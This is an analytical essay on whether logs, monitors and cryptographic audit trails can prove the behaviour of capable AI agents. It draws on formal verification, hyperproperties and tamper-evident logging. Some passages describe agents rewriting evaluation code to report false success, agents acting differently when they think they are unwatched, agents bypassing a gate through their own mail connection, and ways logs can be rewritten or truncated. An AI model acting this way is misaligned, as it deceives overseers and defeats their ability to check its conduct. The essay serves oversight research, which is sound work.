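# Whether audit trails can prove how a very capable AI system behaves over time

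## What it means to observe a system and to prove something about it

An audit trail is a log that lets someone who was not present check later what happened. Accountants and computer-security teams have long used audit trails, and developers, regulators and vendors now propose them for AI systems that act in the world. Some offer a tamper-evident log, in which any later change can be detected, as proof that a system is safe. From December 2027, Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

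The stakes rise as AI systems become more capable, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work that people do. Such a system may act faster than people can follow and may understand that it is being recorded.

### Agents, harnesses and logs

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, over many steps. The software that makes this possible, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, carries out the model's tool calls, and feeds the results back until the task ends. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

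In machine learning, "harness" used to mean a suite for running evaluations (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026), and some researchers still use it that way. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "scaffold" for the tools, prompts and feedback loops around a model and "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hosts and grades it. For audit trails, the software around the model is what matters, because it usually also writes the log.

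NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. It defines an audit trail more strictly, as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from its beginning to its result.

Zhao gives a case constructed for teaching. A firm runs an agent that reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them out. On 6 March 2026 it sends an attachment to a press address. Simplified, the agent's log entry looks like this:

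```
id:          tx-23
agent:       doc-agent
account:     alvarez
tool:        send_email
recipient:   press@example.net
attachment:  fingerprint 41ab...07
approval:    confirmed in chat window, 2026-03-06 15:40:05 UTC
```

The identifier lets a reader match the entry with records kept elsewhere. The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that changes if the file changes. The last line records a click in the agent's own interface under Alvarez's account. The entry does not show whether Alvarez opened the attachment or why the model chose that recipient.

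A real run leaves a much larger record than this. Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into inputs (task instructions, tool settings, any hidden system prompt), execution (each model output, tool call, result and error message) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). Execution can range from a few calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with several sub-agents running at once. Even the agent's starting input can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply part of it.

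### Observability

The exact meaning of observability comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman introduced it in 1960. An engineer describes a machine by its state, a list of numbers $x$ that changes over time, and by its output $y$, the part that the instruments read. In the simplest case time moves in steps and everything is linear:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k)$$

The matrix $A$ governs how the state changes, and $C$ describes the sensors. The system is observable if the readings uniquely determine the starting state $x(0)$. Anyone who knows $x(0)$ and $A$ can compute every later state, so observability means that the system's full internal state can be reconstructed from the readings.

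A short calculation settles whether a given system has the property. The first reading is $Cx(0)$, the next is $CAx(0)$, then $CA^2x(0)$, and so on. For a state of $n$ numbers, stack the first $n$ of these:

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{\,n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

The readings determine $x(0)$ if and only if this matrix has rank $n$, meaning it has $n$ linearly independent rows. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese add, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, that a state that stays hidden for $n$ steps will stay hidden however long the recording continues.

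Take a state with two components, and a sensor that reads only the first:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The observability matrix has rank 1, but the system is observable only if the rank is 2. If both components start at 1, the output shrinks to about 0.005 after fifty steps, and anyone watching the instrument would conclude that the system is settling down. Meanwhile, the other component has grown to about 117. It never affects the output, so no number of further readings would reveal it.

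A different sensor would make the example system observable. If the sensor reads the sum of the two components, $C = [1\;\;1]$, the observability matrix has rank 2, and two readings are enough to recover both numbers. Engineers also use a weaker requirement called detectability, which the Rutgers lecture notes *Controllability and Observability* define as the condition that every unstable mode is observable. A detectable system can have unobservable components, provided they die away by themselves. With the original sensor, the example isn't even detectable, because the unobservable component grows.

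The timing of measurements can also hide part of a system's state. Dahleh and colleagues consider an oscillating particle and an instrument that samples its position at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period, the readings carry no information about the particle's velocity, no matter how many there are.

This theory applies to AI agents only by analogy, because nobody can write down $A$ and $C$ for a large language model with tools, and no rank test exists for one. But whether a hidden quantity can be recovered still depends on both the system and the sensor, and choosing what a harness logs is choosing a sensor. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory more literally, treating a prompt that the user cannot see as part of the hidden state. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, more than 30% of distinct hidden trajectories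 led to the same visible text, even over 100 successive outputs. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a real language model can have this problem.

Software engineers use the word "observability" more loosely. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project for collecting monitoring data, describes it as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. The data used to answer them are traces, metrics and logs, and a program has enough of these when its developers can troubleshoot it without adding more. Observability in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the questions the developers have. The definition also assumes that they trust their own instruments.

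### Verifiability

Verifiability is how far an outside party can establish that a claim is true without trusting whoever makes it. The claim therefore has to be stated first, and Zhao requires four things to be specified before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to meet these requirements. An auditor could instead test the claim that in March the agent emailed attachments to outside addresses only as version 3 of the firm's policy P-7 allows, and find it supported, contradicted or undecidable.

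The firm's email agent shows that a system can be observable without being verifiable. Suppose its log is accurate and has an entry for every email the agent sent in March. The firm can then see everything it wanted to see. But an outside auditor who has only the log cannot rule out that the agent sent one more email without approval and didn't log it. The log would be the same in either case, so no sound rule can distinguish the two, and the claim that the log is complete is undecidable for the auditor even though it is true.

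The agent sent one email, tx-19, on 4 March, and its log lists a permission for it. The firm's authorization server, which issues these permissions, recorded that Alvarez approved this one for the same recipient and attachment. The mail gateway, run by another team, logged the delivery four seconds after the approval, with a matching fingerprint. These three records were written separately and agree. If the server and gateway record accurately, as Zhao assumes, an auditor can conclude that this email met the policy. The auditor still knows almost nothing about what else the agent read or drafted that month, and has yet to match the other March deliveries.

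Experiments with coding agents show the same split. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave readers the record a harness had written and two items from outside that record: the output of a failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end. Those two items can establish what the fault was and what the code became, but readers had to rely on the harness's record for everything the agent did in between.

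### Three meanings of "provable"

A mathematical proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions, and the conclusion holds in every case that fits them. The rank test and the argument about the two Marches are both examples. Zhao proves the latter under a model in which the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents one, and independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. Such a theorem applies to a real deployment only to the extent that the deployment fits the model. For example, if the mail gateway has a bug, the verdict may be wrong even though the theorem is still true.

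Cryptographic proof applies to particular data or a particular computation. A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key signed a specific set of bytes. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, can expose later edits. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed its rules while revealing nothing else. All of these methods depend on assumptions about which calculations are infeasible and who holds the keys, and none of them can show that a record accurately describes an event. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records as it ran, its hash chain verified on all 28 of them.

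For auditors and courts, proof is evidence that meets an agreed standard for justifying a conclusion, though new evidence may overturn that conclusion. Under the international auditing standards that Zhao borrows from, auditors check whether recorded events occurred and, separately, whether the books contain every event. Dai and colleagues take their title from the courtroom. They call a record hearsay if only its writer vouches for it, and evidentiary if someone who was absent can check it without trusting the writer. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, is also meant to provide this kind of proof.

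ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published an argument that uses "proof" in the auditor's sense throughout. In its example, an internal assistant accurately answers a question about executive pay from someone who had no right to the data. A transcript of the prompt and answer would not reveal the problem. To find it, an auditor needs to know who made the request, which data the system retrieved and under what authority, which controls were in force, and which model and configuration were running.

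A cryptographic signature on entry tx-23, the email to the press address, could prove that nobody changed the entry, but not that Alvarez authorised the email. In Zhao's case, he had not authorised it in the way the policy demands. The authorization server, whose log was complete for the period, held no permission covering it. The intact record of a confirmation was evidence only of a click. A phrase such as "cryptographic proof of safe behaviour" hides the step from proving that a record is unchanged to judging that the system behaved safely.

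### Five questions about any such proof

A claim that a log proves how an agent behaves contains five separate questions:

1. Is the record unaltered since it was first written?
2. Is it complete and true?
3. Did the named system produce it?
4. Does the recorded behaviour meet the stated property?
5. Will the property still hold later?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. In another part of Zhao's case, the firm hands over a signed log with three emails, and every signature verifies, but the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or the log may have lost the entry. A person may also have used the same account, in which case the doubt is about who sent the email rather than whether the log is complete. Even if all four are accounted for, somebody has to compare them with the policy. A computer can check whether a permission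 names the right recipient, but no log field can establish whether an email "discloses no identifying information", because that depends on what the text means. Full compliance in March also would not prove compliance in April, since the firm may have changed the model, the tools or the task by then.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists a different set of five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list suits an investigator who has to assign blame after an incident. It doesn't cover future behaviour, which a developer needs to make a case about before giving an agent more freedom.

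### Who might falsify the record

How well a safeguard works depends on the attacker. Signatures and hash chains work well against outsiders, such as an intruder covering their tracks, because outsiders typically reach the log after the event and without the signing keys.

The operator is harder to guard against. A firm that faces a lawsuit or a regulator may hold the keys and control the harness, so it can omit an event before the record is sealed. Cryptography applied to the firm's own entries cannot reveal an event the firm never entered. The firm can also rebuild the whole chain afterwards, unless an outside party holds a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of the log at an earlier moment.

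The third candidate is the agent itself, since some of its tools may reach the machine that holds the log. Kirgis and colleagues list cases, first reported by the evaluation organisation METR, in which agents modified evaluation code so that it reported success whatever their actual performance. Those agents changed scoring code rather than an audit log, but tampering with a log would likewise mean altering the tool used to examine them. An agent can also mislead without breaking in, because the log includes its own account of what it is doing, and the harness can accurately record an explanation that is false.

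Records can also be faulty even when nobody has falsified them. Dai and colleagues found that when one widely used coding harness rejects a model's reply, it saves neither the reply nor a record of the rejection.

Zhao's model treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, which is reasonable for a regulator who trusts neither. But a very capable agent may deceive an honest operator, who then needs proof as much as the regulator does. The operator and the regulator need different sources of evidence. A mail gateway run by the firm's own IT department, outside the agent's control, can give the firm an independent record of what its agent sent. A regulator who suspects the firm can't treat that record as independent, because the firm produced it.

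## Which properties a finite record can settle

Suppose nobody has altered a log, every entry is true, no relevant event is missing, and the named system produced it. For some requirements, an auditor still can't tell from the log whether the system's behaviour complies, however long the log is. This is because of the requirements' logical form, so better logging can't fix it.

The following log, invented for illustration, belongs to an agent that emails documents on request and needs a person's approval for each email:

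```
1  request   r1   send the budget summary to Chen
2  ask       r1   may I email Chen file 7c2e?
3  approve   r1   email Chen, file 7c2e
4  send      r1   email Chen, file 7c2e
5  request   r2   send the travel summary to Okafor
```

An auditor might hold it against three requirements:

- No email leaves without approval.
- The agent eventually answers every request.
- The agent acts the same whether or not it thinks it is watched.

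### Safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of events in one run. An agent may keep running after the auditor stops reading, so a log often contains only the beginning of a trace. The theory treats complete traces as infinite, repeating the last state forever if a run stops. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as the set of traces that meet a requirement. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set.

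A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Write $\sigma_{..i}$ for the first $i$ steps of a trace $\sigma$, and $\beta$ for any continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if every trace outside it goes wrong at some identifiable step, after which nothing can repair it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_{..i}\,\beta \notin P$$

The approval requirement has this form. If entry 6 recorded an unapproved email to a newspaper, the agent would have broken the requirement at that entry, and no later approval could change that.

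A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning $\alpha$ can rule it out:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

In the example, request r2 is still open. The agent could answer it in entry 6 or in entry 6,000, so however long Okafor waits, the log cannot prove that no answer is coming.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent sends the annual report exactly once" has a safety part, "at most once", which a second sending permanently violates, and a liveness part, "at least once".

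The same construction works for any property $P$. The safety part, $\bar{P}$, contains every trace whose finite beginnings can all be continued into $P$. It is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. The liveness part, $L$, contains every trace that is in $P$ or outside $\bar{P}$. The traces in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite beginning either can be continued into $P$ or has only continuations outside $\bar{P}$, and $L$ contains both kinds of continuation. A finite log can therefore refute a requirement only by refuting its safety part.

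### Three verdicts

Runtime verification checks individual runs of a system against a formally stated requirement. Software turns the requirement into a monitor, a program that reads events in order, either as they happen or afterwards from a log. The main alternative, model checking, examines all possible executions of a system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system in advance as currently impractical if the system contains a large language model.

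Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three possible verdicts. The requirement is violated if no continuation of the log could meet it, and satisfied if every continuation would. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. They argue that a monitor with only "true" and "false" misleads its users, because it has to report "nothing has gone wrong yet" as one or the other.

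The one email in the five-entry log has a matching approval, so the log proves that the agent sent no unapproved emails during those five entries. The verdict on the approval requirement is still inconclusive, because entry 6 could be an unapproved email.

The verdict on "the agent eventually answers every request" is also inconclusive, and this one will remain so however long the log grows, because someone can submit r3 after the agent answers r2. The log does settle the narrower claim that the agent answers r1, because entry 4 records the answer.

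Monitorability captures this difference. A property is monitorable after a finite trace $s$ if some finite continuation $r$ would settle it, so that either every continuation of $sr$ meets the property or every one breaks it. Pnueli and Zaks gave this definition in 2006, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) restates it.

The standard example of a property that no monitor can settle is "$p$ happens infinitely often". Even if the log already shows $p$ a million times, the system could go on producing $p$ forever or never produce it again, and both remain possible however long the log gets. Bauer and colleagues call such a beginning an "ugly" prefix. Further monitoring for this property is pointless because it can never reach a verdict.

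Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to a particular trace, and later authors extended it to properties in two ways. The stricter definition requires that a verdict stay possible after every finite trace, while the weaker one requires this only after some finite trace. An example adapted from Aceto and colleagues meets only the weaker definition: "either the agent gets approval before its first email, or it files status reports again and again forever". If approval comes first, a monitor can report success at once. If an email comes first, the requirement holds only if the agent keeps filing status reports forever, which no monitor can confirm or rule out from a finite trace. Bauer and colleagues used the stricter definition to test 97 formulas from a well-known collection of specification patterns, drawn from real systems, and found 44 non-monitorable.

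Even a monitorable requirement can be violated without the monitor detecting it. The requirement to send the annual report exactly once is monitorable because a second copy would always prove a violation. But an agent that never sends the report also violates the requirement, and the monitor will show "inconclusive" for as long as it runs.

### What a deadline changes

An engineer could reply that nobody needs a requirement that says only "eventually". Okafor wants the travel summary by tomorrow, and a requirement with a deadline is a safety property, whose bad event is the deadline passing while the request is open. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes this change for availability, replacing "no user waits forever", which is not a safety property, with "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum", which is. If the agent must answer within ten log entries, the log settles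 r2 by entry 15. Similarly, "$p$ happens infinitely often" becomes "$p$ happens at least once in every hundred steps".

This reply is mostly right, and it works for many of the liveness requirements that a business would write down. But somebody must choose the deadline, and an answer that arrives a minute late violates the new requirement. Checking a deadline in hours also requires a log that records the passing of time. If nothing follows entry 5, a reader can't tell whether a day passed without activity or the log was copied a minute after that entry, unless the logging software writes regular clock entries.

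Adding a deadline to an open-ended requirement lets a finite log refute it but not confirm it, because the agent may still miss a later deadline. To make the requirement confirmable, the auditor must also fix the period it covers. For example, a perfect log running to the end of 1 April can show whether the agent answered every request it received in March within 24 hours. Zhao's rule that a claim must name its period therefore has a logical benefit as well as a legal one.

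Aceto and colleagues note that every property is monitorable if all traces are finite and the monitor can observe where they end. For example, if the log of a coding task has an entry marking the task's completion, it can show that the agent never answered a question during the task. An agent that a firm keeps running indefinitely has no such end point.

### Requirements that compare runs

A single log cannot show a violation of the requirement that the agent act the same whether or not it thinks it is watched, because the requirement compares behavior across runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all traces the system can produce is one of those sets.

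Their main examples come from computer security. Noninterference requires that commands from users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users observe. The watching requirement has the same shape, with the cue "this session is recorded" as the secret and the agent's actions as the observation. Modelled on a strict version that Clarkson and Schneider discuss, it reads:

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad t[0] \sim t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx t'$$

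$T$ is the set of all traces the agent can produce. The relation $\sim$ means that two runs start with the same task, files and settings, except for any cue about recording, and $\approx$ means that the agent takes the same actions in the same order in both runs. The formula assumes that people and tools respond identically each time.

Two traces can show that an agent violates the requirement to act the same whether or not it believes it is being logged. Suppose an auditor repeats the budget task, tells the agent that logging is off, and records it anyway. This time the agent opens the payroll folder before it asks for approval. The firm's policy lets it read that folder, so neither log breaks a rule by itself, but the pair shows that the agent acted differently. No finite number of matching pairs could confirm that the agent meets the requirement, because it might behave differently on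 the next task.

The evidence is also hardest to get where it matters most. If the requirement concerns runs that nobody records, there are no logs to check. If it concerns runs the agent thinks are unrecorded, the auditor can tell the agent it is not being recorded and then record it covertly, but the log shows only what the agent was told, not whether it believed it. A capable model may work out that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It would then treat both the openly and the covertly recorded runs as watched, so matching behavior would show very little.

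If a firm records everything an agent does, it can read what the agent did instead of inferring it from comparisons. This assurance depends on the coverage of the recording rather than on anything about the agent, so it lapses as soon as the agent can act somewhere the recorder doesn't reach.

Another difficulty is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two watched runs of the same task can therefore differ for harmless reasons, so the strict formula fails. A looser requirement would be that the agent might also do when watched anything it might do unwatched. Clarkson and Schneider prove that no finite set of traces can refute requirements of this kind. If an auditor produces an unwatched run in which the agent opened the payroll folder, the developer can always reply that a watched agent might do so too but hasn't yet. The remaining option is to compare how often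 the agent does something when watched and when unwatched, which gives statistical evidence with an error rate rather than a refutation.

A finite set of logs is enough to refute some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider consider a secret split into $k$ shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and require that a system never output all $k$ across its runs. If $k$ is five, an agent could email a different share in each of five runs, and an auditor would find the violation only by checking the five logs together. Clarkson and Schneider show that whenever $k$ traces are enough to refute a requirement, checking it reduces to checking an ordinary safety property on $k$ runs placed side by side. An auditor can use this method only with access to the logs of all the runs.

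### Refusing an action at a gate

A monitor that reads a log can report a violation only after the agent has committed it, whereas a monitor between the agent and its tools can refuse the action. Schneider, who co-wrote both papers on properties, showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. It observes only the current run, so it cannot exactly enforce a requirement that compares runs. It also cannot predict later steps, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable now even if those steps would have put it right. Finally, it must reject any unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

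A gate also can't enforce some safety properties, such as a maximum wait in seconds, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. It can enforce a maximum wait counted in the program's own steps, but only because a halted program takes no more steps, and halting it still leaves Okafor without a travel summary.

A simple gate can enforce the approval requirement. It keeps a list of approvals, checks each outgoing email against the list, and blocks any email without a match. This works because the requirement holds at the start, when no email has left, and the gate then releases an email only if it finds a matching approval. Each step therefore preserves the requirement, so it holds after any number of steps.

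This argument covers every run of the agent behind the gate, including future and unrecorded runs, which no log can cover. It applies however capable the agent is and whatever it thinks about being watched, because the argument concerns a short program rather than the model.

The argument depends on Schneider's conditions that the gate sees every relevant step, that it can stop the program, and that the program cannot tamper with it. An agent with a command line might open its own connection to a mail server, and the proof would not cover emails sent that way. The firm has to close such routes through engineering, which is usually harder than writing the gate.

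A gate also can't make an agent useful. Removing behaviour never breaks a safety property, so a gate that blocks every email meets the approval requirement. In Schneider's shop example, once a customer has paid, the gate can block everything the seller does except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing. Monitors that can also delay or insert actions can enforce somewhat more. Such a monitor could hold an email in a queue until it is approved, but couldn't make anyone approve it.

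Researchers have begun to build such gates for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, counts eight that verify behaviour at runtime, seven of which also enforce it. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one specification language both to check finished traces and to enforce rules as the agent runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into logic and constrains the model's output to obey them. Its developers report 100% conformance and no harm on several benchmarks. They also report that the agents completed tasks at least as well as with existing guardrails, which is more informative because any working gate should score 100% on the rules it enforces. Neither result shows that the rules covered everything that mattered.

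### Requirements that no log field records

Monitors and gates both need someone to define which events count as an email or an approval. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one, including obscure ones. Conversations raise the same problem. TemporalGuard, a system that *SoK* describes, converts the messages in a conversation into yes-or-no statements and then checks rules about their order. Checking the rules is mechanical, but converting the messages requires interpreting what each one means.

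Sometimes the record lacks ordinary data that developers could have logged. For example, a rule against emailing any address that came from an untrusted document can be checked only if the record shows where each address came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether recorded attacks in existing security benchmarks contain enough information for such checks. It concludes that enforcing rules that depend on an agent's history requires reliable provenance and suitable instrumentation.

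A record of an agent's actions can't by itself settle whether the agent deceives. Suppose an agent tells a client that it checked all the figures, and a perfect log shows that it opened only two of the five spreadsheets. The log proves that the statement was false. But deception, as people usually understand it, also requires that the agent meant the client to believe something the agent thought was untrue. The agent may have lost track of the files, or taken "all the figures" to mean the ones in the summary. A message can also mislead by leaving something out, even if everything it says is accurate.

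Somebody has to label each message as deceptive or not, and competent people may disagree. A monitor can then apply the rule "no deceptive message" without error, but its verdict can still be wrong if a label is wrong. Adding a field called "deceptive" to the log would only store one judge's opinion. This problem is separate from Rice's theorem, which limits what a single algorithm can decide about all programs, because it arises even for one finished run that everyone can read in full.

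The judge is often another language model. In the survey, nine of the 38 studies use heuristic or mixed methods, mainly a model acting as judge, reinforcement learning or looser forms of alignment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes checking after the run as mostly model-assisted. Such a judge may be accurate, but its verdict is a classification that can be wrong and does not follow logically from the log.

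Developers can replace parts of the broad requirement with narrow ones. For example, "The agent reports that the tests pass only after a log entry shows that they passed" is a safety property, and a gate could enforce it if the agent had to make such reports in a fixed format. This rule would stop one common kind of false claim, but an agent could still mislead its users, for instance by running only the tests it expected to pass.

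## How a log is made tamper-evident

A monitor or an auditor can judge only the log they are given. An ordinary log is a text file, and anyone with write access can change a line without leaving a trace. Cryptographers have known since the early 1990s how to make such changes detectable, and in 2026 several developers applied their methods to AI agents. The methods require little computation, but all of them can detect tampering by the log's own operator only if someone else holds a checkpoint.

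### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that share one. The fingerprint depends on the exact bytes, so writing the same entry with its fields in a different order changes it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this problem with a strict binary encoding that allows only one way to write each entry.

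A hash chain links the entries by including each fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\; h_{i-1})$$

The chain starts from an agreed value $h_0$, such as a row of zeros. Suppose an agent asks to email a salary table, a person refuses, and the agent sends it anyway. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters:

```
1  request  r8   send the salary table to Chen    h1 = 5c1e
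2  ask      r8   may I email Chen file 9a04?      h2 = b870
3  refuse   r8                                    h3 = 21df
4  send     r8   email Chen, file 9a04            h4 = e653
```

Someone who wants to hide the violation changes "refuse" to "approve" in entry 3. A reader who recomputes the chain now gets 94aa for that entry, where the log has 21df. The editor can replace 21df with 94aa, but $h_4$ was computed from the old value, so the mismatch moves to entry 4. To remove the mismatch, the editor has to replace the hash of every later entry through the end of the log.

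### Rewriting the whole chain

The last entry has no next link, so once the editor has replaced $h_4$ with its new value, say 07c2, the log passes every internal check again. Rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take less than a minute at the speed that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their recorder. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for agents, describes how an operator can use the same method to delete an embarrassing day's entries and re-seal the rest.

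The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the log's final value recorded by an outside party. If that party wrote down e653 before the edit, they can detect the change because the log now ends in 07c2. This one short value is enough to detect a change to any earlier entry, because each of them affects it. The checkpoint must be stored where the editor can't change it, since anyone who can rewrite the log can also rewrite a checkpoint stored beside it.

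The idea of linking records comes from *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which describes how to certify when somebody created or last changed a document. A time-stamping service could do this by signing a date, but then everyone would have to trust the service. Linking each certificate to earlier ones removes most of the need for that trust. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it into the middle of the chain, which would change later values that other people already hold. Haber and Stornetta claim that their procedures make false dating infeasible even if the service colludes with the forger.

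A company called Surety has run such a chain since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) describes it as the longest-running chain of hashes and reports that the *New York Times* has printed its current value. A forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in homes and libraries. The checkpoint also has to remain available. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* lists the reliable availability of certain hash values among the conditions for the scheme's security.

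### Signatures and stolen keys

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't create one. An operator who signs $h_4$ vouches for the whole log up to that point.

The operator can sign an edited log's final hash as easily as the original's, but signatures make an outsider's checkpoint more useful. If an auditor holds a signed e653 and the operator later presents a signed 07c2 for the same four entries, the auditor can show both signatures to a court, and the operator can't plausibly claim that the auditor invented e653.

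An intruder who breaks into the logging machine may find the key there. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log whose old entries survive such a theft. In outline, the machine shares a starting key $K_1$ with a trusted party and then repeats three steps for each entry:

1. It computes a short authentication code from the entry and the current key $K_i$.
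2. It derives the next key, $K_{i+1} = F(K_i)$, where $F$ is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.
3. It erases $K_i$.

An intruder who breaks in at entry 1,000 finds $K_{1000}$ and can forge everything from then on. They can't recover $K_{999}$ or any earlier key, so they can't produce valid codes for altered versions of the first 999 entries. The trusted party derives each key in turn from $K_1$ and checks every code. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee developed the same idea in the late 1990s and called it forward integrity. Cryptographers now usually call it forward security.

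The design suits an honest firm that fears its own agent might break into the logging machine. It offers little to a regulator who distrusts the firm, because the firm may have had $K_1$ from the start. In a mailing-list message that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey said that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. He also credited Jason Holt with a version based on digital signatures, which lets people check the log without holding a secret they could use to forge it.

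### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, the operator has to supply a fingerprint for every later entry, which on average means about half a million fingerprints, or 16 megabytes. An auditor who wants to examine three emails has to process much of the log.

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, arranges the same fingerprints differently. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value remains. For the four-entry log, with $L_i$ as the hash of entry $i$:

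$$N_{12} = H(L_1, L_2), \qquad N_{34} = H(L_3, L_4), \qquad R = H(N_{12}, N_{34})$$

The root $R$ serves as the checkpoint. Suppose an auditor holds $R$ and wants proof that entry 3 read "refuse". The operator supplies the entry with $L_4$ and $N_{12}$. The auditor hashes the entry to get $L_3$, combines it with $L_4$ to get $N_{34}$, combines that with $N_{12}$, and compares the result with $R$. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor can check it without seeing the other three entries. The proof also fixes the entry's position, because the auditor must know whether each value goes on the left or the right.

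Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of $2^{20}$ entries, about a million, contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log on this principle and reported a proof of about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. The same proof in a hash chain would average 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes. A tree of 80 million events has 27 levels, so at 20 bytes per hash, the size they used, a proof would need only 540 bytes. Theirs was larger mostly because their prototype stored 20 bytes of searchable attributes with every hash, and its proofs traced a path to the newest event as well as the requested one. That allows up to 54 nodes of 40 bytes, or 2,160 bytes, and the rest is presumably the event itself and its encoding. The 3 kilobytes is a measured average for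 one design, and a plainer tree could produce smaller proofs.

An auditor also needs to know that today's log extends yesterday's. Comparing their roots directly can't show this, because the root always changes when the log grows. Crosby and Wallach solve this with a consistency proof, which they illustrate with a log that grows from three events to seven. The auditor holds both roots, and the operator sends five hashes: one covering events 1 and 2 together, one each for events 3 and 4, one covering events 5 and 6 together, and one for event 7. The auditor can rebuild the old root from the first two hashes, treating the later positions as empty, and the new root from all five. Because both calculations use the same first two hashes, the first three events must be identical in both logs.

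These proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger who knows nobody will ever audit a checkpoint can freely tamper with the events it covers. If auditors choose checkpoints at random, a logger who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught, but every checkpoint needs some chance of an audit.

An inclusion proof also can't show that a list of entries is complete. If an auditor asks for every email to an outside address, the operator could prove that three are in the log and omit a fourth. Crosby and Wallach's attributes address this. The logger flags each such email, passes the flag to every node above it in the tree, and includes the flags in the hashes. The auditor can then check that no branch the operator left out carries a flag. This shows that the operator returned every flagged entry in the log, provided that whoever submitted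 the entries flagged them correctly.

### Cutting off the end

The operator can hide the salary email by deleting entry 4, without editing any other entry. The remaining three entries form a valid chain ending in 21df, because the beginning of a valid chain is always valid.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The hash chain alone detected nine out of ten, missing only the change to the final event. Grouping events into Merkle trees of 100 raised detection to ten out of ten. That result depends on the log's length being an exact multiple of 100, which placed the final event in a sealed group, and on the attacker leaving the sealed root alone. A real operator could cut off the newest events before sealing them, or rebuild the last tree and its root.

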